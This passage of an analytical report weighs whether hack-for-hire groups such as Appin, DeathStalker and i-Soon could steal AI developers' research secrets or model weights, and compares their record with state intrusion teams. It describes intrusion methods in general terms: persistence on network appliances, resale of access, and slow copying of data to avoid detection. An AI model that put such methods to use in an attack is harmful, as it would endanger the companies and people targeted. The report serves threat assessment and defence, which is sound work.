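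Appin had worked on harder targets before it served private investigators. Former insiders told Reuters that it had set up a hacking team for Indian government agencies, and Reuters saw passwords and keystroke logs stolen from Pakistani officials. An Appin memo describes a mission to steal missile and radar information from Chinese military computers, but Reuters could not confirm the mission. Some of the hackers worked in safe houses that the military controlled, and were effectively part of a state intrusion team while they did. They kept their skills when the company turned to private clients, so Appin may have been capable of more than those clients asked for.

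Reuters' sources say Appin turned to private clients after angry intelligence agencies cancelled their contracts, but it isn't clear how completely it made that change. Fagerland and colleagues looked at attacks from late 2010 to early 2013 and found far more affected computers in Pakistan than anywhere else. If Appin was behind those attacks, either some government work continued or other people were using the same tools.

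Appin's finances suggest that private clients rarely paid for a long and difficult operation. A draft document for investors estimated its revenue at nearly $1 million for the financial year ending in 2009, which is about RAND's upper limit for one OC3 operation. A newspaper publisher in the Dominican Republic, who ordered hacking attempts on more than 200 people's accounts, told Reuters that he paid $5,000 to $10,000 a month. Even at the higher rate, he would have needed more than eight years to spend $1 million.

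### DeathStalker and its tools

DeathStalker mostly targets law offices, financial advisers and financial technology companies. In 2020 Securelist found traces of one of its programs in ten countries. The victim receives an email with a file that looks like a document. Opening the file installs a small program that takes regular screenshots and runs any scripts its operators send. Securelist described the program as a foothold inside the victim's network that lets the operators bring in more tools.

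Securelist's *DeathStalker targets legal entities with new Janicab variant*, from December 2022, describes some of those tools, including a keylogger and a program that opens a hidden tunnel from the victim's computer to the attackers' server. Through the tunnel, the operators can browse the computer's drives or relay their own traffic through the computer. Other machines in the office will receive that traffic as if it came from a colleague. An intruder needs something like this to move around a network, but not to steal email from a mailbox.

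However, Securelist lists what the tools can do and does not follow the operators from one computer to the next inside any particular firm. It traced one campaign back to early 2015, but the length of a campaign is weak evidence of how long the group stayed inside any one firm. The programs do start again whenever the computer restarts, which gives the operators basic persistence.

DeathStalker has also improved its methods, unlike the account hijackers that Mirian and colleagues hired. In 2020 Securelist judged that a small group or even a skilled individual could have made its tools. In August 2022 Securelist reported on a campaign against currency and cryptocurrency traders in which the group had spent two years updating its software to avoid detection and had used hundreds of domains. It had also found new ways to deliver malicious files. At first it posed as an investor, such as a diamond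 trading company, and sent a link once the target replied. Later it also sent documents through the chatbots on its targets' websites.

Securelist called this the most evasive campaign it had seen from the group, but it also found bugs, an oversized main program and activity that was easy to spot. It concluded that properly configured security software would still block most of the attack, and that the group's methods were good enough for "soft targets". It counted ten organisations as "compromised or targeted" over about a year, so the number of successful break-ins may be lower.

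Passkeys and hardware keys don't stop this type of attack because the malicious program runs on the user's computer. It can read what the user reads and may be able to use accounts that are already open, so a company has to stop it from running. In its report on Janicab, Securelist says that allowing only approved programs and tightening operating system settings are effective against DeathStalker, because the group relies on scripting languages that most office staff never need. An AI developer could apply those rules to its lawyers and accountants fairly easily, but its researchers are harder to protect this way because running new code is part of their job.

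### A malicious plug-in at an architecture firm

The most carefully tailored attack was on an international architecture and video production company that worked on luxury property developments. Vrabie, Rusu and colleagues investigated it for Bitdefender in 2020 and described it in *More Evidence of APT Hackers-for-Hire Used for Industrial Espionage*. The attackers used a malicious plug-in for 3ds Max, a 3D graphics program. Bitdefender thought the attackers might have sent the plug-in to the victim, according to Vumetric's *Mercenary Cyberspies Used Autodesk 3ds Max Exploits in Attacks* (2020).

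Vrabie and colleagues concluded that the attackers knew beforehand which programs and security product the company used, and tested their files against that product. Once inside, the attackers collected lists of the files on each victim's computer. They evidently read these lists and built a separate version of their uploading tool for each victim, with the names of the files they wanted written into it. Another tool reduced its activity when the user had Windows Task Manager open, so that it would not stand out.

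This method would work well against research secrets. Someone who reads the file list first can take only one design document, which produces far less traffic than copying everything on a machine, as the Telenor intruders did. But Vrabie and colleagues do not report how long the attackers were inside or which files they took, and they do not describe any movement from a computer to the company's servers.

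Bitdefender's shorter account, *APT Hackers for Hire Used for Industrial Espionage* (Arsene, 2020), says that the attackers exploited a previously unknown vulnerability in 3ds Max, which would make the case an exception to the rule that hired hackers use known flaws. The full report describes a less impressive attack, in which 3ds Max ran a malicious script as a plug-in. Autodesk, which makes the program, had recently warned users about a similar one. Such an attack requires knowledge of a specialist program and its users, but it probably takes much less work than a zero-day exploit that breaks into a phone without the user clicking anything.

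### The difficulty of proving that a group is for hire

Bitdefender did not establish that anybody had hired these attackers. Vrabie and colleagues wrote that the case "likely" belonged with earlier mercenary attacks, mainly because property developers compete for contracts worth billions and might pay to spy on a rival. Packet Storm's *Mercenary hacker group targets companies with 3Ds Max malware* points out that the report lacks the information to support the mercenary label. But Vumetric's summary leaves out "likely" and calls the attackers a hack-for-hire group, so people who read only the summary would think the matter was settled.

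The argument about DeathStalker is somewhat stronger. The group collected sensitive business information from firms in many countries, and Securelist saw no ransomware and no theft of payment details for resale. This behavior fits a hack-for-hire business, but Securelist acknowledged that the group could also be an information broker that steals first and looks for a buyer afterwards. An early version of one DeathStalker program checked for a type of cryptocurrency wallet, which fits ordinary theft better than either explanation, although a later version dropped the feature.

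Research on Bahamut, a group that spied on people in the Middle East and South Asia, shows how investigators infer that hackers are for hire. Bellingcat's *Bahamut Revisited, More Cyber Espionage in the Middle East and South Asia* (2017) connected the group to a further campaign because the attackers had registered and hosted their domains in similar ways. Bellingcat called the connection "faint" but thought the wider range of activity strengthened its hypothesis that Bahamut was for hire. However, if researchers mistake two separate groups for one, its targets will also seem unusually varied.

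Private investigations of the Telenor attack found links to firms and servers in five countries, according to newsinenglish.no. One trail led through an Indian security firm to an American computer expert with ties to the National Security Agency. The US Department of Homeland Security denied any involvement. Nobody has publicly identified a client, so even this attack, the best-known company intrusion connected to a hack-for-hire firm, may not have been commissioned.

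The strongest evidence that hackers were for hire comes from operators whose known work was mostly hacking email accounts. Void Balaur published a price list, and Appin's own records contain its customers' orders. The evidence of hire is weaker for groups with better tools for working inside a company's network. Any one of these groups supports the view only if it was for hire and could move through a network. If, for example, the chance of the first were 70 per cent and the chance of the second 60 per cent, and the two were independent, the chance of both would be 42 per cent.

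But the view is true if even one group of hired hackers can do this. If three groups each have a 42 per cent chance of being able to, the chance that at least one can is about 80 per cent (1 − 0.58³). These figures are invented, and the cases are not fully independent, because the same security companies apply the same reasoning to several of them. Still, one can reasonably think the view is probably true while doubting each example.

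### How far the intruders got

None of these cases shows a hired group stealing the best-guarded asset of a well-defended technology company. The Telenor case comes closest, and the company's staff detected the intruders after they had taken executives' email and files. The other victims were mostly law offices, brokers and similar firms, and the published accounts do not suggest they had especially strong defences. The emails, documents and plug-in all required an employee to open or install something.

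These groups may be able to go further. Marius Kjeldahl of Norway's national security authority told a newspaper that most companies did a good job with firewalls but far too little beyond them, newsinenglish.no reported after the Telenor attack. His agency's tests had shown that a determined attacker could break into most systems connected to the internet. At a company that does little beyond firewalls, an intruder with DeathStalker's tunnel could probably reach other machines without much difficulty. But success at an ordinary company is weak evidence that the same intruder could succeed at a hardened one.

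The evidence is also getting old. These intrusions took place between about 2012 and 2022, and both attackers and defenders have better tools now.

Hired groups have a better record against the kinds of firms that work for AI developers. DeathStalker's usual victims are law and finance firms, and Vrabie and colleagues suspected that the architecture firm's attackers were really after its clients' plans. An AI developer's outside lawyers may keep its patent drafts, contracts and merger plans on computers that its own security team doesn't manage. The lawyers would have no reason to hold its model weights, but a patent draft could contain a research secret.

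## The view that the main danger is what they pass to states

A hired hacker who gets no further than a researcher's mailbox or an outside lawyer's files may still have something a government could use. If so, the hardest target an operator could reach alone is a poor guide to the danger it poses. The operator only has to do part of the work, and a state with better hackers or more computing power can do the rest. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention that a thief might sell a research secret to a better-resourced actor, but only as a possibility.

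A theft could benefit a government in four ways:

- A government orders the theft, and the operator delivers the data.
- The operator steals on its own initiative and then looks for a buyer.
- The operator sells a way into an account or network, and the buyer does the stealing.
- People or tools move between private firms and the state, taking skills or access with them.

There is at least some evidence for each of these, but almost none of it involves AI developers. Much of it is about criminals and government contractors rather than firms that mainly serve private clients.

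### Mailboxes for sale to Chinese agencies

The best-documented seller is Anxun Information Technology, a Chinese company known as i-Soon. Somebody leaked its documents online in 2024, and American prosecutors unsealed charges against its staff a year later, as SecurityWeek's *US Indicts China's iSoon 'Hackers-for-Hire' Operatives* reports. The US Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* names two officers of the Ministry of Public Security, China's national police, and eight people who worked for i-Soon. Its claims are only allegations, but they give unusual detail about prices, customers and failures.

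i-Soon's main customers were the police and the Ministry of State Security, which handles foreign intelligence. The company worked with at least 43 of their bureaus, some of which operated independently of one another. It charged the equivalent of about $10,000 to $75,000 for each mailbox it broke into, and more for analysing the contents. One of the services that Mirian and colleagues hired charged $384 for a Gmail account, so the Chinese agencies paid roughly 26 to 195 times as much, though for very different targets. i-Soon's revenue reached tens of millions of dollars in about 2021, while Appin once estimated its own at nearly $1 million. Government customers can evidently support a much larger hacking business than private investigators can.

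i-Soon seems closer to a hack-for-hire operator than to part of the state, at least in the jobs it started on its own. At times it had more than 100 employees, and most of its known work was for government agencies. But it built its own tools, looked for customers among many separate bureaus and chose some of its targets itself, none of which a unit under full-time government direction would need to do.

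i-Soon did many of the jobs on orders, and prosecutors accuse the two police officers of assigning some of the targets, Fortune (2025) reports. In February 2017, on police instructions, i-Soon broke into the email of an executive at a Hong Kong newspaper and handed over the contents. Three months later, it also gave data from that mailbox to the Ministry of State Security. Because stolen data can be copied, an operator that stole research secrets for a private client could also pass them to a government, and the client might never find out.

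In other cases i-Soon stole data first and looked for a buyer afterwards. In 2022 it took emails from the New York State Assembly and offered them to several branches of the Ministry of State Security. To attract interest, it showed officers a message that members of a religious group banned in China had sent to an assembly representative. i-Soon also broke into the email server of a large American religious organisation, gained access to about 200 addresses and tried to sell that access to both ministries. At least one agency expressed interest and gave it further instructions.

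i-Soon was not stealing at random. Its victims were mostly people and institutions that its customers were known to care about, such as dissidents, news organisations and foreign ministries. By the same logic, contractors would start breaking into AI developers on speculation once agencies had asked for AI research often enough to make a sale seem likely.

i-Soon's record against well-defended targets was poor. In 2017 it sent phishing messages to more than 100 accounts at the US Defense Intelligence Agency and failed to get in. The next year a former employee tried about 63 accounts at the Department of Commerce and its trade agency, and failed partly because the trade agency required more than a password. But in early 2020 i-Soon got into at least 21 accounts at an American research university and took data, which prosecutors do not describe, from several of its systems. The university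 is the victim whose holdings most resemble an AI developer's, though its defences were probably weaker than those of a hardened company.

Other American cases come closer to commercial secrets. The US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions China-based Hacker* describes Zhou Shuai, a Shanghai data broker who sold stolen data and access to hacked networks from at least 2018. Zhou and his partner, the hacker Yin Kecheng, had technology companies among their victims, and in early 2021 Zhou brokered the sale of documents stolen from an American defence contractor. In 2020 he appeared to be working from a list of wanted information that almost certainly came from Chinese intelligence services. The items the Treasury mentions include telecommunications data, border crossings and media staff, but no commercial research. A hacker with such a list can steal data before anyone orders it and still be fairly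 confident of selling it.

State customers have also been interested in research. The US Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged* describes two hackers who allegedly worked with a provincial state security department. They targeted intellectual property and COVID-19 research, and also hacked for personal profit.

### Selling a login instead of the data

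An operator that sells access only has to obtain a login, which phishing firms already do well. It doesn't have to find, understand or extract the valuable files. The buyer gets past the first stage of an intrusion without sending a phishing message that investigators might trace.

States use logins that other people have stolen. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Cybercrime* (2025) describes a campaign against European organisations by APT29, which Google links to Russia's foreign intelligence service. A common password-stealing program had infected some of one target's computers shortly before the creation of the session token that APT29 used to enter the target's Microsoft 365 accounts. Google concluded that APT29 had probably obtained the logins from someone else's criminal campaign.

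A Chinese-language hacker or group that Google calls UNC5174 seems to supply access more deliberately. It has claimed ties to the Ministry of State Security and breaks into organisations for profit. In February 2024 it used a newly announced flaw in remote-support software to compromise hundreds of institutions, mainly in the United States and Canada. Google then saw several groups linked to China use the same exploit. UNC5174 may have been helping them, or they may have obtained it another way.

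A state can also take over another hacker's access without paying for it. Google found that Turla, a group it links to Russia's security service, had registered expired web domains that criminals had used to control widespread malware. Computers that were still infected then connected to Turla, which chose targets in Ukraine from among them. A hack-for-hire firm that leaves its malware on a victim's computer after a job could give a state team a way in too.

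These suppliers were criminals or possible contractors, and none was clearly a hack-for-hire firm. But a state that will use a login stolen by a criminal's malware would presumably also use one that a hack-for-hire firm got by phishing.

#### How often company accounts change hands

*A Large-Scale Analysis of Attacker Activity in Compromised Enterprise Accounts* (Shah, Ho and colleagues, 2020) looked for signs of such a trade in login records from August 2019 to January 2020, covering 159 hijacked accounts at 111 organisations. The researchers first separated the attackers' logins from the employees' by looking for places and devices the employee had not used before. In a check of 20 accounts, 94 per cent of the events this method labelled malicious were labelled correctly.

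The researchers then looked for signs that a second attacker had taken over. In 74 accounts, the attackers' logins had a gap of at least a day. For each account, they compared the logins before the longest gap with those after it. They divided the number of provinces that appeared in both periods by the number that appeared in either, and did the same for internet providers. A result of 1 means the two periods were identical, and 0 means they had nothing in common. In 50 accounts, or 31 per cent of the full sample, the result was 0.3 or less on both measures. One explanation is that the original attacker had sold the account.

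Another possible explanation is that the same attacker changed internet connection during the gap, although Shah and colleagues found that attackers' connections were usually fairly stable. Two attackers might also have tricked the same employee separately or found the same leaked password. In 30 of the 50 accounts, the later logins opened Office applications at a higher rate than the earlier ones. That fits a buyer using the access they paid for, but it also fits a single attacker who checks that a password works and comes back later.

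The study is better evidence that attackers may pass on company logins than that those logins reach states. It identified no attackers or buyers. In 78 per cent of all the accounts, the attackers opened only email applications, whereas a state team after an AI developer's secrets would probably explore further. The organisations were all customers of one security company, Barracuda Networks, whose software had detected the hijackings, so an attacker careful enough to avoid detection would not appear in the sample.

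### BITTER and the movement of people and tools

The campaign that used fake login pages and the Android spyware ProSpy may have involved people who worked for both a private firm and a state team. Lookout linked it to BITTER with moderate confidence. A public database of malicious addresses listed one site that distributed ProSpy as BITTER's, based on a researcher's post on X. The post led to a search for servers with the same technical fingerprint, which found a second site that had controlled Dracarys, an older Android spyware that Meta attributed to BITTER in 2022.

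Lookout then compared the two programs. Both divide the spying among components with similar names, take numbered commands and pose as secure messaging apps. But they are written in different programming languages and were developed years apart. Any one of the similarities could be coincidence or copying, so the case for a link depends on how many there are.

The choice of victims fits BITTER less well. Its earlier targets generally matched the interests of the Indian government, which is one of the main reasons researchers suspect a tie to it. Nobody had previously seen BITTER attack activists or opposition politicians in the Middle East. Lookout could not tell whether BITTER had taken on new kinds of work or overlapped with a hack-for-hire firm, perhaps through shared staff. It found no direct link to any known hack-for-hire firm.

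An older finding makes some overlap more plausible. In 2020 Lookout found that BITTER's Android program BitterDawn contained the same custom labels as a program linked to Bahamut. Parts of an Android program use such labels to send each other instructions, and developers make up their own. Lookout had not seen these labels in any other app it had analysed. Shared code or a shared developer is a better explanation than chance, but the labels don't show who used them first. Lookout calls Bahamut a known hack-for-hire group, which is more definite than Bellingcat's 2017 hypothesis.

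None of this shows that the Indian government received anything the hackers stole. If the overlap is real, a private client may instead have benefited from skills or code that originated in government work. Appin's staff had similarly moved from working in military safe houses to working for private investigators. In China, help has gone in both directions. i-Soon trained police officers to hack on their own, and a police officer once gave i-Soon the administrator's password for a newspaper's website.

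The worry for an AI developer is that a hacker who reads its researchers' email for a private client will later join a state team. The hacker would already know what each researcher works on, whom they trust and perhaps which of their accounts are easiest to break into. The hacker could share this knowledge without copying any files, so investigators would have little chance of noticing.

### What reselling an AI secret would take

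An operator that broke in without a client's order would have to recognise a research secret before it could sell it. i-Soon could tell that a message from a banned religious group would interest Chinese intelligence. But an important change to a training method may look like a few ordinary lines of code, and only somebody who knows the field would realise that rival companies don't do it. An operator could hire such a person, though few are likely to employ one already. Model weights are much easier to recognise but harder to steal because of their size.

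The operator would also need to know a buyer. A contractor with dozens of government customers can easily find one, and brokers can help others. In February 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the US sanctioned Operation Zero, a Russian broker that trades in exploits. The US Treasury, quoted by MeriTalk, said the broker acquired at least eight hacking tools stolen from an American company, which had made them only for the US government and selected allies, and then sold them to at least one unauthorised user. So at least one kind of stolen technical secret has a working market. But far fewer governments can use a new training method than an exploit, because a training method requires chips, data and engineers. A phishing firm that works for private investigators may not know any government that could use one.

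Someone selling access to a mailbox can easily prove that the access is real by showing one email and keeping the rest. i-Soon's former operations chief received samples of this kind when he tried to sell access to South Korean foreign ministry mailboxes after leaving the company. A research secret that fits in a few sentences is harder to sample, since the buyer may not need to pay after reading it. If the seller holds back the important part, the buyer can't tell whether the method works, and testing it might take an expensive training run. A long document or a large codebase would be easier to sell because the seller could reveal only a section. A seller of model weights would have to hand over part of the file or show something that the public version can't do, because someone with an ordinary paid account could also show the model answering questions.

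Stolen access can lose its value before a sale. The South Korean deal depended on an associate of i-Soon who had lost access to the mailboxes and never regained it. Research secrets last longer, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect some to give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. They note that from 2012 to 2023 the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a secret that halves the computing power needed gives the buyer the equivalent of about eight months of ordinary progress, an advantage that lasts until others discover the secret or find something better. A seller who doesn't understand the secret would struggle to judge how long the advantage will last.

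The legal risk depends heavily on where the thief lives. Prosecutors allege that i-Soon's employees kept hacking even though they knew they could face American sanctions and criminal charges. The US State Department has offered up to $2 million for information leading to the arrest or conviction of Zhou or Yin, but the offer may have little effect while their government has no interest in arresting them. The sanctions on Operation Zero were the first under an American law against the theft of trade secrets. Such sanctions would hurt a broker who needs foreign banks and travel more than a contractor paid by a local police bureau. An operator in a country that cooperates with American police would take a much larger risk.

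These difficulties tend to occur together. A contractor like i-Soon has buyers, analysts and some protection, and may lack only someone who understands AI research, while an ordinary phishing firm could lack nearly all of these. A government order removes most of the obstacles, because the buyer specifies what to take and waits for delivery. A firm that sells access doesn't need to understand the secret either, and a login is quick to test. Stealing AI secrets without an order is therefore the least likely of these routes, except for firms that already sell to a state with a large AI industry.

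### Why a state with better hackers might buy

Leading states have intrusion teams far more capable than any known hack-for-hire firm, and they could attack an AI developer themselves. If they are going to do so anyway, hiring a hacker matters only as much as it improves their chances. The most capable states may therefore gain the least from it. In a hypothetical case, a bought login might raise a leading state's chance of success from 50 to 52 per cent, while raising that of a state with little hacking ability from 1 to 10 per cent.

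One reply is that outsiders provide deniability. The Daily Herald's *US charges Chinese hackers, government officials in broad cybercrime campaign* reports that American officials see contractors as a way to give Chinese state security cover. In i-Soon's case the cover lasted for years, until the company's documents leaked and prosecutors charged two police officers. Contractors can also be careless. The first of i-Soon's internal rules on phishing was "No batch sending", repeated three times, yet prosecutors say the company targeted more than 100 accounts at the Defense Intelligence Agency in one operation. An attempt like that can alert the target, so a state that badly wanted an AI company's model weights might prefer to keep contractors away from that company.

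Cost is a better reason to outsource some jobs than others. Google Threat Intelligence Group points out that buying malware and logins can be cheaper than developing the means to get them. An agency also doesn't lose one of its own tools if investigators discover one it bought. A leading state would be unlikely to risk an operation against a frontier model to save $75,000, but low prices let it target many more people. At i-Soon's rates, the $10 million that RAND allows for an OC4 operation would buy between 133 and 1,000 mailboxes. That could cover much of an AI developer's senior research staff, along with former colleagues and outside lawyers, if their accounts were no harder to break into than i-Soon's usual targets.

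States without strong intrusion teams of their own have the most to gain from hiring, but many of them also lack the computing power and engineers to exploit a research secret. The most likely customer is a rich country with large data centres, ambitions in AI and a modest intelligence service. A hired firm could give such a country some access to an AI developer when it would otherwise have none.

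### The theft from Mistral AI

Nobody has publicly documented a hired group selling an AI developer's secrets to a state. The nearest known case is an attack by criminals on the French developer Mistral AI. *Cyberattaque contre Mistral AI* (Durand, 2026) reports that Mistral confirmed an attack in May 2026 that came through its software supply chain. The hackers claimed to have five gigabytes of code and asked for $25,000 for internal files. Mistral described the affected code repositories as non-critical.

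Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026) names Mistral AI among the victims of TeamPCP, a group that allegedly broke into more than 1,000 organisations. On 26 August, police in Australia arrested two men they accuse of being core members. An attack this broad doesn't look like the work of a group hired to steal from one AI developer.

Three weeks after the arrests, an advertisement on a criminal forum offered Mistral's source code for sale. *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that Mistral denied that anyone had broken into its systems. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reports that the code looked a lot like the material from May. If it was the same material, somebody was still trying to sell it four months later.

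The $25,000 that the hackers asked for in May is within the range that i-Soon charged for a single mailbox. The files may not have been worth more, or the thieves may not have known how to value them. A seller with a good contact in a foreign intelligence service would also have had less need to advertise on a forum. But an intelligence officer can also answer a public advertisement. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that when criminals publish a victim's data to force a payment, state agencies can collect it.

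The AI goods that criminals sell most openly are much simpler than weights or research secrets. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report on stolen access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which sellers offer at discounts of up to 97 per cent. Some sellers replace the login for free if the developer blocks the account. A buyer can test a login in seconds and use it without special knowledge, but gets only the use of the model, not its weights or the methods behind it.

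The lack of a known sale to a state is weak evidence that none has happened. Neither buyer nor seller would have a reason to reveal it, and the developer might not know it had lost anything. Prosecutors say i-Soon hacked for Chinese agencies from at least 2016, but its documents did not leak until 2024. With a similar delay, a sale of AI secrets in 2026 would become public in about 2034.

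## What state teams do that hired hackers have not been shown to do

The leading AI developers may already have defences that would stop a good hack-for-hire firm but not a good state team. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report of 4 December, in which two people familiar with the matter said that both companies were at or just below SL3, a security level RAND designed to stop attackers such as industrial spies and well-known criminal groups. Two unnamed sources are weak evidence for a precise rating. But if the rating is roughly right, the danger that hired hackers pose to these companies depends on how far the hackers fall short of state teams.

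Hired hackers seem to have few exploits for unknown flaws, and nobody has shown them staying inside a company's network for long. Both limits could hold them back, but the lack of exploits is easier to get round, because state teams often manage without them and because exploits are for sale, whereas the ability to stay inside a network is harder to buy.

### The BRICKSTORM thefts

The state case that most resembles an attack on an AI developer is a 2025 campaign against technology companies by spies linked to China. They used BRICKSTORM, a backdoor program that let them return to a system whenever they liked. According to Charrier and colleagues, they went after client data and the companies' intellectual property, potentially including source code and internal development documents. An AI developer keeps many of its research secrets in the same kinds of files.

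Spies install the BRICKSTORM malware on network appliances, such as the gateways that staff use to log in from home. This works well because the appliances can't run ordinary security software and have little storage in which investigators might find traces, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which draws on break-ins that Google's Mandiant business investigated in 2025. The malware also routinely survives restarts and standard clean-ups. Intruders have stayed for nearly 400 days this way, while many companies keep logs for only 90. A company that found such an intruder on day 400 would have lost the first 310 days of records, probably including any record of how the intruder got in.

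Some network appliances have a built-in function for recording the traffic that passes through them. Kutscher says spies who break into these devices can use it to collect sensitive data and unencrypted passwords. This can spare them some of the riskier work of moving between staff computers, where security software might notice them.

Charrier and colleagues suggest that the spies may also have stolen source code because it makes new flaws in a company's products easier to find. The spies could then exploit those flaws against the company's customers. This might take years to produce results. A government that spies on thousands of organisations has reason to fund such work, while a client who wants one rival's files does not.

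The spies may have been contractors rather than officials, so some of the skills credited to states may belong to private companies.

### Where the two kinds of attacker differ

| Stage | State teams | Hack-for-hire operators |
|---|---|---|
| First access | Phishing, infected staff laptops, flaws in network equipment | Phishing, malicious attachments and plug-ins |
| Unknown flaws | Regular use, about half of it against network and security equipment | None among the 2025 cases that Google attributed |
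| Lateral movement | Passwords captured on network devices, which open other systems | Suitable tools, such as DeathStalker's tunnel, but no well-documented case |
| Persistence | Often months, sometimes more than a year | About five weeks at most at Telenor; unknown in most other company intrusions |
| Avoiding detection | Malware on devices that security software can't monitor | Some tests against the victim's security software, but also noisy copying and stolen files left in the open |
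| Supply-chain access | Theft of suppliers' source code; break-ins at IT providers | No well-documented case |
| Human agents | North Korean workers inside foreign companies | No well-documented case |
| Legal protection at home | Strong while the government wants the work done | Uneven, and dependent on local police and courts |

Supply-chain attacks reach a company through a firm whose products or services it uses. *Jade Sleet Linked to Indian IT Provider Breach With FLATROOF and ROOFDECK* (The Hacker News, September 2026) described a break-in at an Indian IT services provider. Jade Sleet, a group that researchers link to North Korea, got in through the MacBook of an engineer who helped run the provider's software systems. IT providers often hold logins to their customers' systems, so a break-in at one can help attackers reach many other companies.

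Criminals also attack through supply chains. Kutscher describes attackers who break into suppliers of online software, steal the keys stored there and use them to enter the customers' systems. The criminals who attacked Mistral AI in May 2026 also came through its software supply chain. A hired group could probably learn to do the same, but it has less reason to, because breaking into a supplier can give access to many companies and a client usually pays for access to only one.

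North Korea gets its citizens hired for remote technology jobs at foreign companies, usually under false names. These workers have genuine logins and a good reason to be on the system, so they don't need an exploit or a backdoor. There is no known case of a hack-for-hire firm using an insider. But these firms often work for private investigators, who might be able to bribe or recruit an employee, so the lack of a known case is weaker evidence that they can't do this than it is for the technical stages.

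State teams and hired firms differ only in degree in their legal protection. A state team can try again after investigators expose it, because its own government won't arrest it. A hired firm may be nearly as safe. Norwegian police, for example, traced the Telenor attack to New Delhi and then closed the case. But a private business can lose its protection. Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* (2026) mentions Sara Hamou, who managed the corporate network of the spyware vendor Intellexa. A Greek court sentenced her to eight years in prison, pending appeal, over a spyware scandal in Greece, even though Intellexa did business with governments.

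### Who used the zero-days of 2025

Charrier and colleagues attributed the exploitation of 42 of the 90 zero-days they counted for 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google* article gives most of the breakdown. Spyware vendors or their customers used 15, and probably three more. State espionage groups used 12, and probably three more. The espionage groups were based in China, Russia, the United Arab Emirates and other countries, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026). Charrier and colleagues attributed the other nine to financially motivated groups.

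These numbers add up to 42, which leaves none for hack-for-hire groups as a separate category. If the 42 were a random sample of all zero-days, such groups' true share would probably be below 7 per cent, because a 7 per cent share would give only about a 5 per cent chance of finding none in the sample (0.93⁴²). But the sample isn't random, because Google's researchers know some groups far better than others. An exploit used by an obscure hired group would more likely be among the 48 that they could not attribute.

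The nine zero-days attributed to financially motivated groups show that attackers can use them without a government behind them. Hackers from the extortion group FIN11, or associated with it, used zero-days in four of the last five years. In 2025 an extortionist claiming ties to the brand that FIN11 mostly uses was exploiting Oracle's business software weeks before a patch existed. Charrier and colleagues also mention UNC4895, a Russian group that both steals for profit and spies, and that used two zero-days in 2024. They do not say that it works for clients, but it is the closest example in their data of a private group that spies with zero-days.

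Just over half of the zero-day exploitation attributed to state groups involved security products and edge devices, such as the routers and gateways that connect a company's network to the internet. Spyware vendors concentrated on phones and browsers. An intruder can use a flaw in a gateway to enter a company's network, while a flaw in a phone gives access to one person's messages and files.

Chinese groups have a further advantage because they seem to share exploits with one another. Separate groups increasingly exploit the same flaw at around the time it becomes public. A hired firm without access to shared exploits has to find flaws itself, buy them or wait until they are public, and waiting has become less useful. Kutscher estimates that attackers now begin exploiting a flaw, on average, seven days before the vendor releases a patch. A group that starts after the patch is released poses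 little threat to a company that patches quickly.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

The median intrusion that Mandiant investigated in 2025 went unnoticed for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and the same for the North Korean workers. Kutscher gives no separate figure for hack-for-hire groups.

The 14-day figure would be a poor substitute. It includes many ransomware attacks, in which the criminals announce themselves after locking the victim's files, so their short stays reflect their goals as much as their ability to hide. The hired account hijackers in the experiment by Mirian and colleagues also stayed briefly by choice, downloading the mailbox and never coming back. The Telenor intruders are a better comparison because they were still copying executives' files when the company caught them. Their stay of perhaps five weeks is longer than Mandiant's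 overall median but less than a third of the median for espionage.

A single case can't establish how long hired groups could sustain an intrusion, and the way investigators identify spies may exaggerate the difference between hired groups and state teams. An investigator who finds a patient, quiet intruder will naturally suspect a state, so some long intrusions in the espionage figures could be the work of hired groups. *Bulgaria Discovers Massive Government Breach After Five Years of Undetected Spying* (Paganini, 2026) reports that intruders copied 130 gigabytes of Bulgarian government files over five years. The attacker remains unknown, but a state seems most likely, since few private clients would pay for five years of access to a government.

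State-linked teams can be careless as well. *GitHub History Exposes Two Years of Chinese Espionage Orders* (Arghire, 2026) describes Chinese-speaking spies with victims in 23 countries who controlled their malware through public pages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Traffic to GitHub looks normal at a software company, which may be why they chose it. But GitHub keeps a history of changes, so researchers could read two years of the spies' instructions. Dark Basin made a similar mistake when it left its phishing kit's code online.

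### Why a large theft takes time

An intruder who wants model weights must first learn which servers hold them, who can reach them and what normal traffic looks like. Some of this is in internal documents, but the intruder can learn much of it only by watching the network. The intruder must then get to the right server, which may mean waiting until an administrator logs in on a machine the intruder already controls, or until somebody leaves a permission too broad.

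A longer stay can greatly improve an intruder's chance of reaching the weights. If there were a 1 per cent chance each day of a mistake that gave access to them, an intruder who stayed for 14 days would have a 13 per cent chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁴). The chance would be 71 per cent over 122 days and 98 per cent over 400. The 1 per cent is invented, and a company with strict controls may make such mistakes much less often. But an intruder with modest skills who can wait a year could do better than a brilliant one whom the company removes after two weeks.

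The last task is to move the data without raising an alarm. In Bulgaria the intruders averaged about 71 megabytes a day, less than many people use watching videos. The Telenor intruders averaged at least 190 megabytes a day if the emails came to 6.6 gigabytes, and Telenor's staff noticed the traffic. The two victims monitored their networks very differently, so we can't infer a safe speed from the comparison, but it does illustrate why patient intruders copy data slowly.

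Even a patient thief would find weights difficult to steal. At the Bulgarian rate, copying one terabyte would take about 38 years. A thief with 122 days would have to copy more than 8 gigabytes a day, and one with 400 days would need 2.5 gigabytes a day, about 35 times the Bulgarian average. These figures assume that copying starts on the first day, so the real rates would be higher. That much traffic might go unnoticed if it came from an engineer's laptop, but it should stand out if it came from a server that has no reason to send anything outside the company. Neither the Bulgarian case nor BRICKSTORM shows a spy removing terabytes unseen, so staying in a network for a long time improves a state team's chances of stealing weights but does not guarantee success.

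### State teams often get in by simple means

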